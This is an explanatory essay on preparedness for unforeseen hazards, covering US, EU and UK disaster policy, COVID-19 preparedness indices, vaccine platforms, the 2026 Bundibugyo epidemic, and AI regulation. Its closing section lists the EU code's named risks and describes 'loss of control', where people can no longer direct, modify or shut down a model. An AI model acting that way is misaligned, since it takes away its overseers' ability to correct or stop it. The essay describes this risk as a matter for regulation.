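On 18 March 2025, President Donald Trump ordered a review of the American approach. The White House's *Executive Order 14239* (2025) directed officials to recommend changes that would move policy on preparedness, emergency response and critical infrastructure away from all-hazards planning. It specified a "risk-informed approach" for infrastructure. It also required a National Risk Register that would quantify natural and malicious threats to infrastructure and guide federal budgets and private investment.

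The order gave little reasoning beyond a general preference for local control and simpler rules. The White House's *National Resilience Strategy* (2026), published in June, gave a fuller argument. The administration contends that all-hazards planning has "reached the limit of its utility" because disasters keep costing taxpayers more. It thinks the existing system handles isolated emergencies better than disruption that spreads from one system to another. It also believes states have come to rely on federal money even for predictable disasters, and so have too little reason to protect themselves.

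Some of this is persuasive. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry likewise criticised planners for treating emergencies as separate events, and a state that expects others to pay for its flood damage has less reason to stop people from building on flood plains. But who should pay is a separate question from how to plan, and a state government could use either method. Rising costs aren't strong evidence against all-hazards planning either, because costs also rise when people build more expensive homes in dangerous places or when the weather becomes more extreme.

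The two methods are compatible, because all-hazards planners have always had to decide which capabilities to buy first, and an estimate of the risks helps them decide. The greater danger to preparedness for unforeseen hazards is that officials will leave some risks out of the estimate. The administration wants them to use realistic assessments instead of "extreme, speculative, or fantastical scenarios".

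Suppose floods cause $10 billion of damage in an average year, and a rare disaster with a 0.1% annual chance would cause $20 trillion. The expected loss from the rare disaster is $20 billion a year, twice that from floods, so officials who included both would give priority to the rare one. If they dismissed it as fantastical, they would in effect count its risk as zero, as they would for any hazard they hadn't thought of. The British inquiry studied a disaster that planners had left out, and recommended almost the opposite of this approach.

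Critics have focused on the loss of federal help. *Alone in the Storm*, an article on the *Kentucky Law Journal*'s website, calls the shift "a drastic departure from traditional models". The think tank CEPR says the phrase "risk-informed" disguises a much smaller federal role in preparing for and recovering from disasters. The National Association of Counties was less alarmed at first. Its article *White House signs executive order examining state and local preparedness* pointed out that the order produced recommendations and did not itself transfer costs or duties to local governments.

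### What followed the order

The administration missed its own deadlines. The strategy was due within 90 days and came out about a year late. The risk register was due in November 2025, but the White House was still describing it as a future project in June 2026. In *White House plan targets stronger infrastructure, disaster preparedness* (2026), the consultant Mary Scott Nabers expects the strategy to affect how agencies judge risks and set priorities, though it may not immediately change how the government responds to or pays for emergencies.

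Less than two weeks before the 2025 hurricane season, FEMA's acting head cancelled the agency's four-year strategic plan without a replacement, Taft and Elliott reported in *FEMA Has Canceled Its 4-Year Strategic Plan Ahead of Hurricane Season*. Several employees couldn't remember that ever happening before.

A council that Trump appointed to review FEMA published its final report on 7 May 2026. It made ten main recommendations and proposed more than 150 related actions, according to KPMG's *Navigating the FEMA Review Council Final Report* (2026). The council would give states more responsibility but keep federal search-and-rescue teams, emergency medical teams and the public warning system, according to Infrastructure Report Card's *FEMA Reform Proposal Signals Major Shift in Disaster Policy*. All-hazards planners value such generic capabilities, so the proposal would change who pays and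 who leads more than which tasks the federal government prepares for.

Small and rural communities would be most at risk if their states didn't make up for the reduced federal role. In *FEMA Review Council Report, Like President Trump, Is Out of Touch*, Udvardy (2026), an analyst at the Union of Concerned Scientists, called the council's recommendations "completely out of step" with the country's needs. Congress was divided largely along party lines.

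### Europe and Britain keep the general approach

Eight days after Trump signed his order, the European Union published a Preparedness Union Strategy that explicitly adopts an all-hazards approach. It drew on a 2024 report by Sauli Niinistö, a former president of Finland, which has long involved companies and ordinary citizens in planning for war and other crises. The strategy's 30 main actions include larger stockpiles, minimum preparedness standards for essential services, and advice to households on managing for at least 72 hours without help.

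The EU also plans a joint assessment of risks and threats across its member states, so it combines general planning with the kind of ranking that the American administration wants. Its main weakness is that national governments remain responsible for most emergency planning, and the EU can't make all of them hold the same stocks or train the same number of responders.

Britain has also kept its general approach while trying to correct the faults that COVID-19 exposed. Officials had already added more varied pandemic scenarios to the 2022 risk assessment, and a senior health official told the inquiry that her department would build its preparations around "core capabilities" instead of separate plans. In January 2025, the government responded to the inquiry's recommendations by giving the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister, a stronger role in emergencies that affect the whole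 of society. The government published its Resilience Action Plan in July.

That autumn, ministers and officials took part in Exercise Pegasus, a national pandemic exercise spread over several months. The organisers used a fictional outbreak of an enterovirus, from the group of viruses that includes polio, so participants couldn't simply follow the old influenza strategy. They had to decide when to close schools and restrict contact between people. Britain had entered the COVID-19 pandemic without guidelines for when to impose a lockdown, as the epidemiologist Mark Woolhouse told the inquiry.

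## Preparedness scores and deaths from COVID-19

An exercise like Pegasus can test a country's plans only against an invented disease. COVID-19 was a real disease that reached nearly every country, and almost none had planned for it. Two systems had already scored countries on their general capacity to handle outbreaks, so researchers could check whether countries with high scores had fewer deaths.

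### How countries earned their scores

The Global Health Security Index (GHS Index) rates 195 countries from 0 to 100. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security launched it in October 2019, about two months before Wuhan announced its first cases. Their researchers answered 140 questions about each country and grouped the answers into 34 indicators and six categories, according to *Impact of pre-COVID-19 epidemic preparedness on the trajectory of the pandemic*, a study of African countries. The categories are prevention, detection, response, the health system, compliance with international norms, and the risk environment, which includes the quality of government, inequality and public confidence.

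Each indicator has a weight. Within prevention, for example, immunisation counts for 19.5% and oversight of research that people could misuse counts for 14.4%. A country with no immunisation programme and perfect marks for everything else would still score 80.5 for prevention. In a real outbreak, good rules on animal health can't make up for the lack of a working test, though averaging is a reasonable way to summarise many capacities.

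WHO's Joint External Evaluation (JEE) measures the capacities that the International Health Regulations require. *Joint External Evaluation scores and communicable disease deaths* describes it as voluntary and led by national governments with WHO's support. Outside experts visit the country and agree with its officials on a score from 1 to 5 for each indicator. *Evaluation of joint external evaluation to COVID-19 and other infectious diseases mortality* reports an average score of 2.70 across 96 countries. Detection had the highest average, 3.23, and a section covering border crossings, chemical events and radiation had the lowest, 2.30. That low score fits the focal points' doubts about handling anything except infectious disease.

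The GHS Index relies on public documents, so it can count a plan that exists only on paper and miss a capacity that nobody has written about. The JEE doesn't assess the wider political conditions, which the GHS Index includes as the risk environment. Neither can predict whether leaders will use the capacities their country has. Countries also scored better on the GHS Index if they had not restricted travel or trade during earlier outbreaks, although closed borders later protected several countries from COVID-19.

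### The first results pointed the wrong way

If preparedness saves lives, countries with higher scores should tend to have lower death rates. Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, compared both scores with deaths per million people up to 1 July 2020 and found weak positive correlations, meaning that countries with higher scores tended to have higher death rates. The correlations were 0.31 for the GHS Index and 0.37 for the JEE, on a scale from −1 to 1. Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses*, looked only at members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and concluded that the index did not predict how well they coped.

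Timing was part of the problem, because the virus reached rich, well-connected countries early, and in mid-2020 researchers were comparing places at different stages of the pandemic. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, followed major European Union countries and the United Kingdom for longer. The correlation between scores and deaths per person was 0.52 early on, had disappeared by the end of 2020, and was −0.55 by July 2021. Markovic, Salom and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*, also blamed much of the paradox on early outbreaks, older populations, and deaths that officials had attributed to the wrong cause.

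### How age and missing deaths reverse a correlation

COVID-19 was far more dangerous for old people, and rich countries have older populations. Rich countries also record deaths more completely. Suppose three countries score 30, 50 and 70 for preparedness, and preparedness reduces deaths. At any given age, people in the second country are 15% less likely to die of the disease than people in the first, and people in the third are 30% less likely.

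| | Score 30 | Score 50 | Score 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths per 100,000 people aged 65 or over | 1,000 | 850 | 700 |
| Deaths per 100,000 people under 65 | 40 | 34 | 28 |
| Share of population aged 65 or over | 5% | 12% | 20% |
| All deaths per 100,000 | 88 | 132 | 162 |
| Share of deaths that officials report | 25% | 50% | 90% |
| Reported deaths per 100,000 | 22 | 66 | 146 |
| All deaths per 100,000 if 10% were 65 or over | 136 | 116 | 95 |

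The best-prepared country had almost seven times the reported death rate of the worst-prepared one. Including unreported deaths narrows the gap, but the best-prepared country still has nearly twice the death rate because it has four times the share of old people. The benefit of preparedness is visible only in the last row, where all three countries have the same age structure.

Correcting real data changed the results in the same direction, though much less. Ledesma and colleagues made these corrections one at a time in *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (2024), comparing countries 300 days after their first case and holding income constant. A 10% higher GHS Index score was associated with 3% more reported deaths. It was associated with 7% fewer deaths once they allowed for unreported deaths, and 10% fewer after they also adjusted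 for age. Only the last result came close to statistical significance.

### The Lancet study and trust

*Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022), the most influential study on this question, was published in *The Lancet* and covered 177 countries and territories from January 2020 to September 2021. It examined two outcomes separately. The first was infections per person, which reflects how well a country stopped the virus from spreading. The second was the share of infected people who died, which depends more on treatment and on who caught the disease.

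The researchers adjusted infections for season, altitude, population density, income and possible earlier exposure to related viruses. They adjusted the death rate among infected people for factors including age, body weight, smoking, air pollution and income. Age alone explained about 47% of the differences between countries in that rate. The researchers then tested 28 factors that governments can influence, one at a time, with a strict threshold to guard against chance findings.

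Neither the GHS Index nor the JEE was associated with infections or with the death rate among those infected, and neither were separate scores for detection and response. Burundi, the Philippines and the Dominican Republic all had low scores but did fairly well. The clearest pattern was that countries had fewer infections where people trusted the government and, especially, one another. Less corrupt countries also had fewer infections. Trust had no clear relation to the death rate among those infected.

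Bollyky and colleagues calculated that, if the relation between trust and infections were causal, the world would have had 13% fewer infections had every country had at least Denmark's level of trust in government, and 40% fewer had every country had at least Denmark's level of trust between people. A plausible mechanism is that people follow inconvenient rules more willingly when they believe the advice and expect their neighbours to follow it too. In middle- and high-income countries, vaccination rates were higher where trust was higher. Surveys during earlier outbreaks of Ebola and influenza had also linked trust in government to protective behaviour.

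These percentages are much less certain than they appear. Trust is lower in unequal and corrupt countries, so other problems may partly explain its apparent effect. *The Inequality–Pandemic Cycle*, an essay in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, argues that economic inequality is what predicts bad outcomes, although Bollyky and colleagues found no significant relation between inequality and either of the outcomes they studied. Some of the trust surveys also continued into 2021, when a government's success against the virus could already have raised trust in it.

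The infection figures were estimates because most infected people never took a test. For Afghanistan, the estimate was 988 infections per 1,000 people, with a plausible range of 507 to 1,111. The factors the researchers adjusted for left about 61% of the variation in infections between countries unexplained.

### The 2023 reanalysis

Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They studied 183 countries and used excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected without the pandemic, so that a country wouldn't look successful merely because it had failed to diagnose people. To adjust for age, they calculated a ratio for each country:

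excess deaths ÷ deaths expected if each age group had died of COVID-19 at the American rate.

Before the age adjustment, the correlation between the GHS Index and excess deaths was +0.11, too weak to distinguish from chance. After it, the correlation was −0.39. All six categories pointed the same way, but one was much stronger than the rest:

| GHS Index category | Correlation with age-adjusted excess deaths |
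|---|---|
| Prevention | −0.32 |
| Detection | −0.25 |
| Response | −0.34 |
| Health system | −0.29 |
| International norms | −0.21 |
| Risk environment | −0.59 |

After Ledesma and colleagues also adjusted for income, each additional five points on the index was associated with a ratio 0.21 lower, a substantial difference given the world average of 1.79.

The result depends heavily on who estimated the deaths. Ledesma and colleagues took their main figures from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, an American research centre. When they used estimates from WHO or *The Economist* instead, the relation held only for the risk environment, not for the index as a whole. In countries that scored below 40, the institute's estimates were generally two to three times as high as WHO's. Many of these countries don't register deaths reliably, so all three groups had to use statistical models.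 If modellers assume that countries with weak institutions had more unrecorded deaths, they partly build in the relation that researchers are looking for. Several of the study's researchers also worked for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helps produce the index.

Bollyky and colleagues had used the same institute's data and found no association, so the choice of estimates can't fully explain the disagreement. The two teams also measured different outcomes and made different adjustments.

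### Whether the scores only measure wealth

Income can make higher preparedness scores appear to reduce deaths when they don't, just as age can hide a real effect. Suppose every poor country loses 200 people per 100,000 and every rich country loses 100, whatever their scores. If rich countries tend to score higher, higher scores will be associated with fewer deaths, even though improving a country's score would save nobody.

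*Assessments of the performance of pandemic preparedness measures must properly account for national income* (Dieleman, Murray and colleagues, 2024), a response by four of the Lancet study's authors, raised this problem. How researchers adjust for income matters because an extra $1,000 per person probably makes more difference in a poor country than in a rich one. If they treat it as equally valuable everywhere, they may attribute some of the effect of income to the index.

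Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, found a pattern much like the imaginary one. They studied 59 countries with complete monthly death records from 2015 to 2024, so they did not need to model missing deaths. Across the whole sample, countries with higher scores tended to have lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021. When they looked at advanced and emerging economies separately, the relation weakened and was not statistically significant in most years. But each group contained few countries, so the analysis could have missed a moderate benefit. The sample also included few poor countries, because they rarely have complete records.

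*The Global Health Security Index*, by Boyd, Baker and Wilson, summarises their December 2025 study, which is more favourable to the index. They used scores from before the pandemic, adjusted for corruption, and measured income on a logarithmic scale, which treats equal percentage differences alike. They separated 47 islands from 142 other countries and territories because islands can close their borders more easily.

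In non-island countries, higher preparedness scores predicted fewer deaths. For a country with 100 excess deaths per 100,000 people, a score ten points higher predicted about 27 fewer. In island countries, scores made no meaningful difference, and average excess mortality was 59 per 100,000, compared with 193 elsewhere. Many islands with weak health systems had few deaths because they kept the virus out. Studies that combined islands with other countries may therefore have obscured the value of preparedness.

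A modest benefit from preparedness is therefore plausible in countries that couldn't keep the virus out, but its size is uncertain. The most consistent result in the studies of excess deaths is that the risk environment matters, a category that mostly describes how well a society functions rather than its preparations for disease. This fits Liu and colleagues' argument that general weaknesses in a society deserve as much attention as individual hazards.

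### What one pandemic can test

The scores may be more useful for familiar diseases. In the study of 96 countries, higher JEE scores went with lower death rates from other infectious diseases but predicted COVID-19 outcomes poorly. Poverty could explain some of the link with other diseases, since poor countries have both lower scores and more deaths from them. Headley, Kim and Tozan (2025), in *Countries’ progress towards Global Health Security (GHS) increased health systems resilience*, used a stronger method, comparing changes over time in 191 countries instead of a single snapshot. Boyd and colleagues report that in this study, higher GHS Index scores helped prevent childhood vaccination rates from falling between 2020 and 2022. Preparation can therefore benefit a country even if its COVID-19 deaths don't reflect it.

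The studies cover up to about 190 countries but only one virus. Different countries might have fared better against a disease that mainly killed children or spread through water. Bollyky and colleagues also point out that the designers of both systems wanted to identify gaps in a country's defences, not to predict the result of a particular pandemic.

The studies can therefore test whether measured capacity predicts outcomes for one unforeseen disease, but not whether it would help against other kinds of hazard. Neither system measures food reserves or the ability to restart a power grid, for example, so even a perfect correlation with COVID-19 deaths would be weak evidence of how a country would cope with a volcanic winter. Trust might help in both cases, but these studies can't show that it would.

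### Why the United States scored highest and did badly

The United States ranked first on the GHS Index but did badly against COVID-19 for a rich country. Its death rate was more than twice the global average, according to *The Inequality–Pandemic Cycle*, but that comparison is too harsh because many other countries have younger populations and left more deaths uncounted. The reanalysis by Ledesma and colleagues compared each country's deaths with the number expected at American death rates. The ratio for the United States should therefore be close to 1, well below the world average of 1.79. Of the 57 high-income countries in the study, 40 had a lower ratio.

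The United States ranked only 30th in that group for its risk environment, and its strengths elsewhere concealed some serious weaknesses. In the 2019 index it ranked 175th of 195 countries for access to health care, but that one indicator had little effect on its total score. Ledesma and colleagues also blame conflicting state policies, and mixed messages that may have discouraged people from following the rules.

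Testing is the clearest example of how a country can fail to use a capacity it has. The United States had many excellent laboratories. But in early February 2020, the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sent out faulty test kits, and government rules kept many hospital and university laboratories from using their own tests until the end of the month.

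## Vaccines and tests prepared for unknown diseases

The American test kits that failed in February 2020 were for a virus scientists had identified only a month earlier. Nobody can stockpile a test or vaccine for a disease that doesn't exist yet, but researchers can do part of the work beforehand if they correctly guess what kind of microbe will cause it, as some did before COVID-19.

### Disease X and the move to families

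In December 2015, experts at a WHO meeting listed the diseases that most urgently needed research. According to *The Importance of the One Health Concept in Combating Zoonoses*, the list had six known threats, including Lassa fever and dangerous coronaviruses, and a seventh entry for "preparedness for a new disease". In 2018, WHO began to call this entry "Disease X", meaning any unknown microbe that could cause a serious international epidemic.

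Researchers can do little laboratory work on a placeholder, so WHO turned to families of related pathogens. WHO's *Pathogens prioritization* (2024) reports that more than 200 scientists reviewed 1,652 pathogens, covering 28 families of viruses and one group of bacteria. CIDRAP's *Global leaders stress importance of broad-based, cooperative research* explains their proposal that researchers study "prototype pathogens" as guides to whole families. Learning how to make a vaccine against one member of a family should help researchers make vaccines against its relatives more quickly.

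The UK Health Security Agency has rated pathogen families in a similar way, using expert opinion about how known members spread and how severe their diseases are. Its *Priority pathogens* (2025) still urges research on families rated "low", because Disease X could come from one of them. That is prudent, but it gives funders less help in deciding what to leave out.

A virus's family is also a poor predictor of how deadly it will be. Some coronaviruses cause colds, while MERS has killed 36% of people with confirmed infections. In 2023, WHO therefore started a separate initiative that groups pathogens by how they spread. Its first module covers respiratory diseases because they require similar government action, according to *Preparing for the next respiratory pathogen pandemic*. This grouping is more useful for decisions about masks or schools, which Britain's influenza-centred plans had handled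 badly, while the family matters more for vaccines.

### Work done before and after an outbreak begins

| Preparation | Beforehand | After an outbreak begins |
|---|---|---|
| Research on a representative of each family | Learn which part of the virus a vaccine should target | Check that the new virus is similar enough |
| Vaccine platforms | Show that the technology is safe and build factories | Add the new sequence, test the vaccine in people and produce doses |
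| Tests for whole families | Get the tests approved and supply clinics | Identify the exact virus |
| Broad genetic surveillance | Set up laboratories and learn what samples normally contain | Find out whether an unfamiliar sequence is dangerous |

A vaccine platform is a technology that manufacturers can reuse for many vaccines. An mRNA vaccine, for example, carries instructions that cells follow to make a viral protein, which the immune system then learns to recognise. To target a different virus, the manufacturer changes the instructions. *The evolution and future of influenza pandemic preparedness* points out that production can begin as soon as scientists know the relevant genetic sequence, and that it doesn't depend on the chicken eggs that manufacturers use for many influenza vaccines.

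### From MERS to COVID-19

Coronaviruses enter cells using a "spike" protein, which changes shape in the process. A vaccine tends to work better if it shows the immune system the original shape, but that shape is unstable. Researchers at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and their university partners had already solved a similar problem for RSV, a respiratory virus that is dangerous to babies. In 2017, they reported that two small changes kept the MERS spike in its original shape. The same changes worked for SARS, according to *Promoting versatile vaccine development for emerging pandemics*. NIH and the American company Moderna then tested an experimental mRNA vaccine against MERS in mice.

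When Chinese scientists published the sequence of the new coronavirus, NIH and Moderna already knew how to use it to design a vaccine. They settled on a design two days later and gave the first volunteer a dose 63 days after that, according to *The immunology of SARS-CoV-2 infections and vaccines*.

| Step | Date in 2020 | Days after the sequence |
|---|---|---|
| The virus's sequence becomes public | 11 January | 0 |
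| NIH and Moderna settle on a design | 13 January | 2 |
| The first volunteer receives Moderna's vaccine | 16 March | 65 |
| Moderna's main trial begins | 27 July | 198 |
| Britain authorises the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine | 2 December | 326 |
| The United States authorises Moderna's vaccine | 18 December | 342 |

Moderna spent less than 1% of this time on the design. The MERS research let the researchers commit to one design without spending months comparing alternatives, but it could do little to shorten the 144 days of the main trial and the review of its results. The American government also spent billions of dollars on trials and on making doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. This spending was part of the response to the pandemic, but it probably saved as much time as the earlier science did.

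### What transferred and what was luck

The MERS study "paved the way" for Moderna's vaccine, according to *An Update on mRNA-Based Viral Vaccines*. Moderna, Pfizer–BioNTech and Novavax all used a stabilised spike. But the Oxford–AstraZeneca vaccine used an unmodified spike and still prevented most severe illness, while CureVac's mRNA vaccine used the stabilised spike and was only 48% effective. The stabilised spike was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for an effective vaccine, though it probably improved the best vaccines.

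Luck also helped. The new virus belonged to the same branch of the coronavirus family as SARS and MERS. NIH and Moderna had been planning to rehearse a rapid response with Nipah virus, which belongs to a different family, and their coronavirus work would have been much less useful if the pandemic virus had come from that family. The MERS research had also benefited from an accident. A member of the NIH team fell ill after a pilgrimage to Mecca, and his colleagues feared he had MERS, but he had a mild coronavirus. Its spike was easier to study and helped them understand the spikes of other coronaviruses.

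The new virus was also a fairly easy target for a vaccine. Most people's immune systems clear it, which suggested that a vaccine could work. HIV persists in the body, and researchers still have no vaccine against it after four decades. If Disease X resembled HIV, extensive research on a related virus might not help much.

Finally, the pandemic was so widespread that thousands of trial volunteers encountered the virus within months. Earlier research on dengue and yellow fever had similarly helped scientists develop vaccine candidates against Zika, a related virus, in 2016. But the epidemic faded before they could find out whether the candidates protected people.

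MERS itself still has no approved vaccine or treatment, according to *A stabilized MERS-CoV spike ferritin nanoparticle vaccine*. The disease has caused only 2,627 confirmed cases, so companies have little reason to pay for the final trials. Research on a representative pathogen can help prepare for unknown diseases without ever benefiting people who catch that pathogen.

### How many lives the vaccines saved

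Oliver Watson and colleagues at Imperial College London estimated that COVID-19 vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths in their first year based on officially reported deaths, or 19.8 million based on excess deaths. In 2025, John Ioannidis and colleagues estimated that the vaccines had prevented 2.5 million deaths by 2024, with a range of 1.4 to 4 million. They assumed that the virus killed a smaller share of infected people and that vaccines gave less protection. Both teams had to model how many people would have died without vaccines, since this can't be observed.

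Neither estimate measures the value of preparation, because companies would eventually have developed vaccines without the MERS research. Nobody knows how many months that research saved. If it saved three, it saved about 150,000 lives by the lower estimate, since 2.5 million lives over four years is roughly 50,000 a month, and 3.6 to 5 million by the higher estimates. These averages are crude, because a vaccine that arrives just before a large wave saves far more people than one that arrives just after.

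Many people also received the vaccines too late. At the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose, while rich countries were already giving third doses. Watson and colleagues estimated that another 599,300 people would have survived if every country had met WHO's target of vaccinating 40% of its population by then. A platform can shorten vaccine design to days, but it doesn't give poorer countries factories or early access to doses.

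### A relative that the tests missed

The 2026 epidemic of Bundibugyo virus tested the family approach on a relative of a well-studied pathogen. Researchers had long prioritized Zaire ebolavirus, the species that has caused most Ebola outbreaks, and had developed tests, treatments and a vaccine for it. *Closing Critical Gaps in the 2026 Bundibugyo Ebola Response* points out that these products were specific to Zaire.

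*Known pathogen, unprepared system* (Akande, Bright and colleagues, 2026) describes the consequences. The first known patient, a health worker in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, fell ill on 25 April. The local laboratory tested 20 samples with a widely used Ebola test, and all were negative because the test detected only the Zaire species. Those results may have led doctors to suspect malaria or another common disease. The national laboratory in Kinshasa did not identify Bundibugyo until 14 May, by sequencing the virus, which took 16 hours.

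Scientists had known about Bundibugyo since 2007, but none of the 94 products in development against this virus family specifically targeted it. Akande and colleagues want tests that cover whole families or sets of symptoms, because another test for a single species would miss a different relative. Clinics could also use these broader tests for everyday illnesses. In *Species breadth is a preparedness metric*, Hassan, Yusuf and colleagues (2026) suggest a simple audit that scores each type of product by how many of three Ebola-causing species it covers. The audit would have exposed the gap for Bundibugyo years earlier, though a high score would not guarantee protection against a fourth species.

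The vaccine platforms did better. Oxford adapted the technology behind its COVID-19 vaccine, and Moderna adapted its mRNA technology. In *100 days into the Bundibugyo emergency, unprecedented speed is still not enough*, Lurie and Kelland (2026) report that the first volunteers received a vaccine 80 days after the country reported its first case. The equivalent step took more than twice as long in the West African epidemic, even though work on Zaire vaccines had already begun. Lurie and Kelland work for the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds both vaccines.

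On 30 November, Oxford's vaccine entered a trial to test whether it prevents the disease, according to CEPI's *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC* (2026). That was 200 days after the laboratory identified the virus, almost exactly as long as Moderna took to reach the same stage in 2020. By then the epidemic had killed 6,082 people in the DRC, according to Xinhua's *First vaccine targeting Bundibugyo Ebola virus enters efficacy trial in DR Congo* (2026). Researchers have been testing the Zaire vaccine in the same trial since October but don't yet know whether it protects against Bundibugyo.

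### Looking for any genetic material

Even a test for a whole family requires someone to choose the right family. Broad genetic surveillance avoids this by reading all the genetic material in a sample and comparing it with known organisms. During the first known Bundibugyo outbreak, in Uganda in 2007, sensitive tests for the virus's known relatives were negative, but broad sequencing quickly produced more than 70% of its genome, according to *Whole-Genome Sequencing for High-Consequence Emerging RNA Viruses*. In 2026, the first tests failed for the same reason, and sequencing again identified the virus.

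The Nucleic Acid Observatory, a project of the American non-profit SecureBio, routinely sequences wastewater, whereas doctors usually order sequencing only after they become suspicious. One of the Observatory's methods is to look for genetic sequences that are becoming exponentially more common, so it can raise an alarm about a virus that nobody has described. Exponential growth is one of Stauffer and colleagues' ten characteristics.

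The benefit depends on how early the system detects a virus. If infections double every four days, a system that detects a virus when one person in 1,000 has caught it gives officials about 13 more days than one that detects it at one person in 100. Detecting rarer infections requires much more sequencing, which raises the cost. The system could also miss a virus that people don't shed into wastewater.

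Officials also have to share what they find. A Chinese laboratory had most of the new coronavirus's sequence by late December 2019, but the sequence did not become public until 11 January 2020.

### Treatments

Doctors began the COVID-19 pandemic with several drugs that had seemed promising against related viruses. One was lopinavir–ritonavir, an HIV treatment that researchers had tried against SARS and MERS. In a large British trial, 23% of hospital patients who received it died within four weeks, compared with 22% of those who received only usual care. Antibody treatments designed for the new virus worked at first, but by early 2023 none of those the United States had authorised still worked against new variants.

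Dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths by about a third among Covid-19 patients on ventilators. It reduces inflammation and doesn't attack the virus, so its benefit didn't depend on how closely the virus resembled an earlier one. Earlier research on coronaviruses did help with an antiviral, since Pfizer based Paxlovid partly on a compound it had designed against SARS. The United States authorised Paxlovid in December 2021, a year after the first vaccines.

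### A vaccine within 100 days

In 2021, the Group of Seven wealthy democracies backed the "100 Days Mission", which aims to have accurate rapid tests, a first treatment, and a vaccine authorised and ready for mass production within 100 days of a pandemic threat being declared. Modellers at Imperial College London estimated that a COVID-19 vaccine on this schedule would have prevented about 8.3 million more deaths by the end of 2021.

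If the deadline were counted from the publication of the sequence, regulators would have had to authorise a vaccine by 20 April 2020, only five weeks after Moderna's first volunteers received their first doses. To meet the goal, regulators would probably have to judge a vaccine by the immune response it produces, without waiting to see how many people fall ill. They can do that safely only if earlier research on the family has shown which immune response protects people.

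The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026) concluded that the target was "not yet achievable in many areas". Only three vaccine candidates for priority diseases moved to a later stage of trials over the previous year. Research funding for priority diseases other than COVID-19 fell by 29% in the 2024 financial year. Treatments were the weakest area. According to Health Policy Watch's *Global Pandemic Preparedness Report Reveals Lack of Investment in Therapeutics and Vaccines*, the mission had aimed to have two antiviral drugs for each high-risk virus family ready for mid- or late-stage trials by 2026. The Secretariat found that few candidates had progressed that far.

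When Bundibugyo then put the mission to the test, WHO approved the first diagnostic for emergency use 46 days after declaring the emergency. It required a laboratory, but the mission calls for tests that work at the patient's side. On day 100 there was no approved vaccine or treatment. Lurie and Kelland still consider the goal within reach, though CEPI was $128 million short for its Bundibugyo programme at the time. In September, Norway and Britain together pledged up to $240 million for CEPI's work from 2027 to 2031 (CEPI, 2026).

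### The American withdrawal from mRNA vaccines

Much of this work depends on American money. In 2024, the US government was the largest funder of research on platforms for vaccines, tests and treatments, and total funding for these platforms rose by 21%. In May 2025, the government cancelled a contract worth nearly $600 million for Moderna to develop a bird flu vaccine, according to The Cancer Letter's *HHS halts nearly $500M in mRNA-related vaccine contracts*. In August, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) began to wind down 22 more mRNA vaccine projects. HHS valued them at nearly $500 million, which the Secretariat thinks is probably the most the contracts could have cost. HHS allowed a few projects near completion to continue.

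The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., argued that mRNA vaccines "fail to protect effectively against upper respiratory infections like COVID and flu". He wanted to spend the money on platforms he considered safer and that would keep working as viruses mutate, including whole-virus vaccines. Paul Offit, a vaccine specialist at Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, called the decision "just wrong" in AJMC's *RFK Jr axes $500 million in funding for mRNA vaccine development*. He described mRNA vaccines as remarkably safe and effective, and warned that the cuts could leave the country vulnerable in a future pandemic.

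Protection against catching COVID-19 fades within months, as Kennedy says, but protection against severe illness lasts longer, and even the lowest estimate of lives saved is above a million. The whole-virus vaccines he proposes instead can also be developed quickly. China authorised one in December 2020, only weeks after the first mRNA vaccines. But manufacturers have to grow large amounts of virus to make them, and the Chinese ones generally protected people less well. Nobody can know beforehand which platform will suit an unknown virus, so there is good reason to fund several, including mRNA, which produced the first widely authorised COVID-19 vaccine.

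HHS said the decision did not affect its other uses of mRNA. The US State Department also helps fund CEPI's Bundibugyo programme, which includes Moderna's mRNA vaccine.

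## AI rules: named dangers and general criteria

Vaccine researchers can prepare for an unknown virus because they have probably already studied related ones. Governments that regulate advanced AI have less prior knowledge to rely on, since new models can often do things that earlier ones couldn't. The UN's hazard catalogue has no entry for AI, but lawmakers in Europe and the United States have been writing rules for it.

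Lawmakers have used three methods to regulate catastrophic risks from AI. A closed list names the dangers a developer must guard against, such as help with biological weapons. A proxy is an easily measured quantity, usually the amount of computing used to train a model, that brings a developer under the law without naming any danger. General criteria require the developer to look for any risk with certain properties. The European Union uses all three.

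### How the EU defines a systemic risk

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of the most advanced "general-purpose" models, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) reprints the Act's definition. The risk must be specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because so many people use the models or because of foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", for example through the many companies that build products on one model.

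The EU AI Act's definition of systemic risk names no specific hazard. *Recital 110 Systemic risks of general-purpose AI models* gives examples, such as major accidents and disruptions of critical sectors, but introduces them with "include, but are not limited to". The definition still excludes many risks because it covers only those specific to models with advanced capabilities. If a small, cheap model can do the same harm, other laws have to cover the risk.

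The code of practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission, explains how developers can meet these duties. It is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't follow it must show in another way that it complies with the Act. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused.

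Signatories must assess every model covered by that chapter for four named risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
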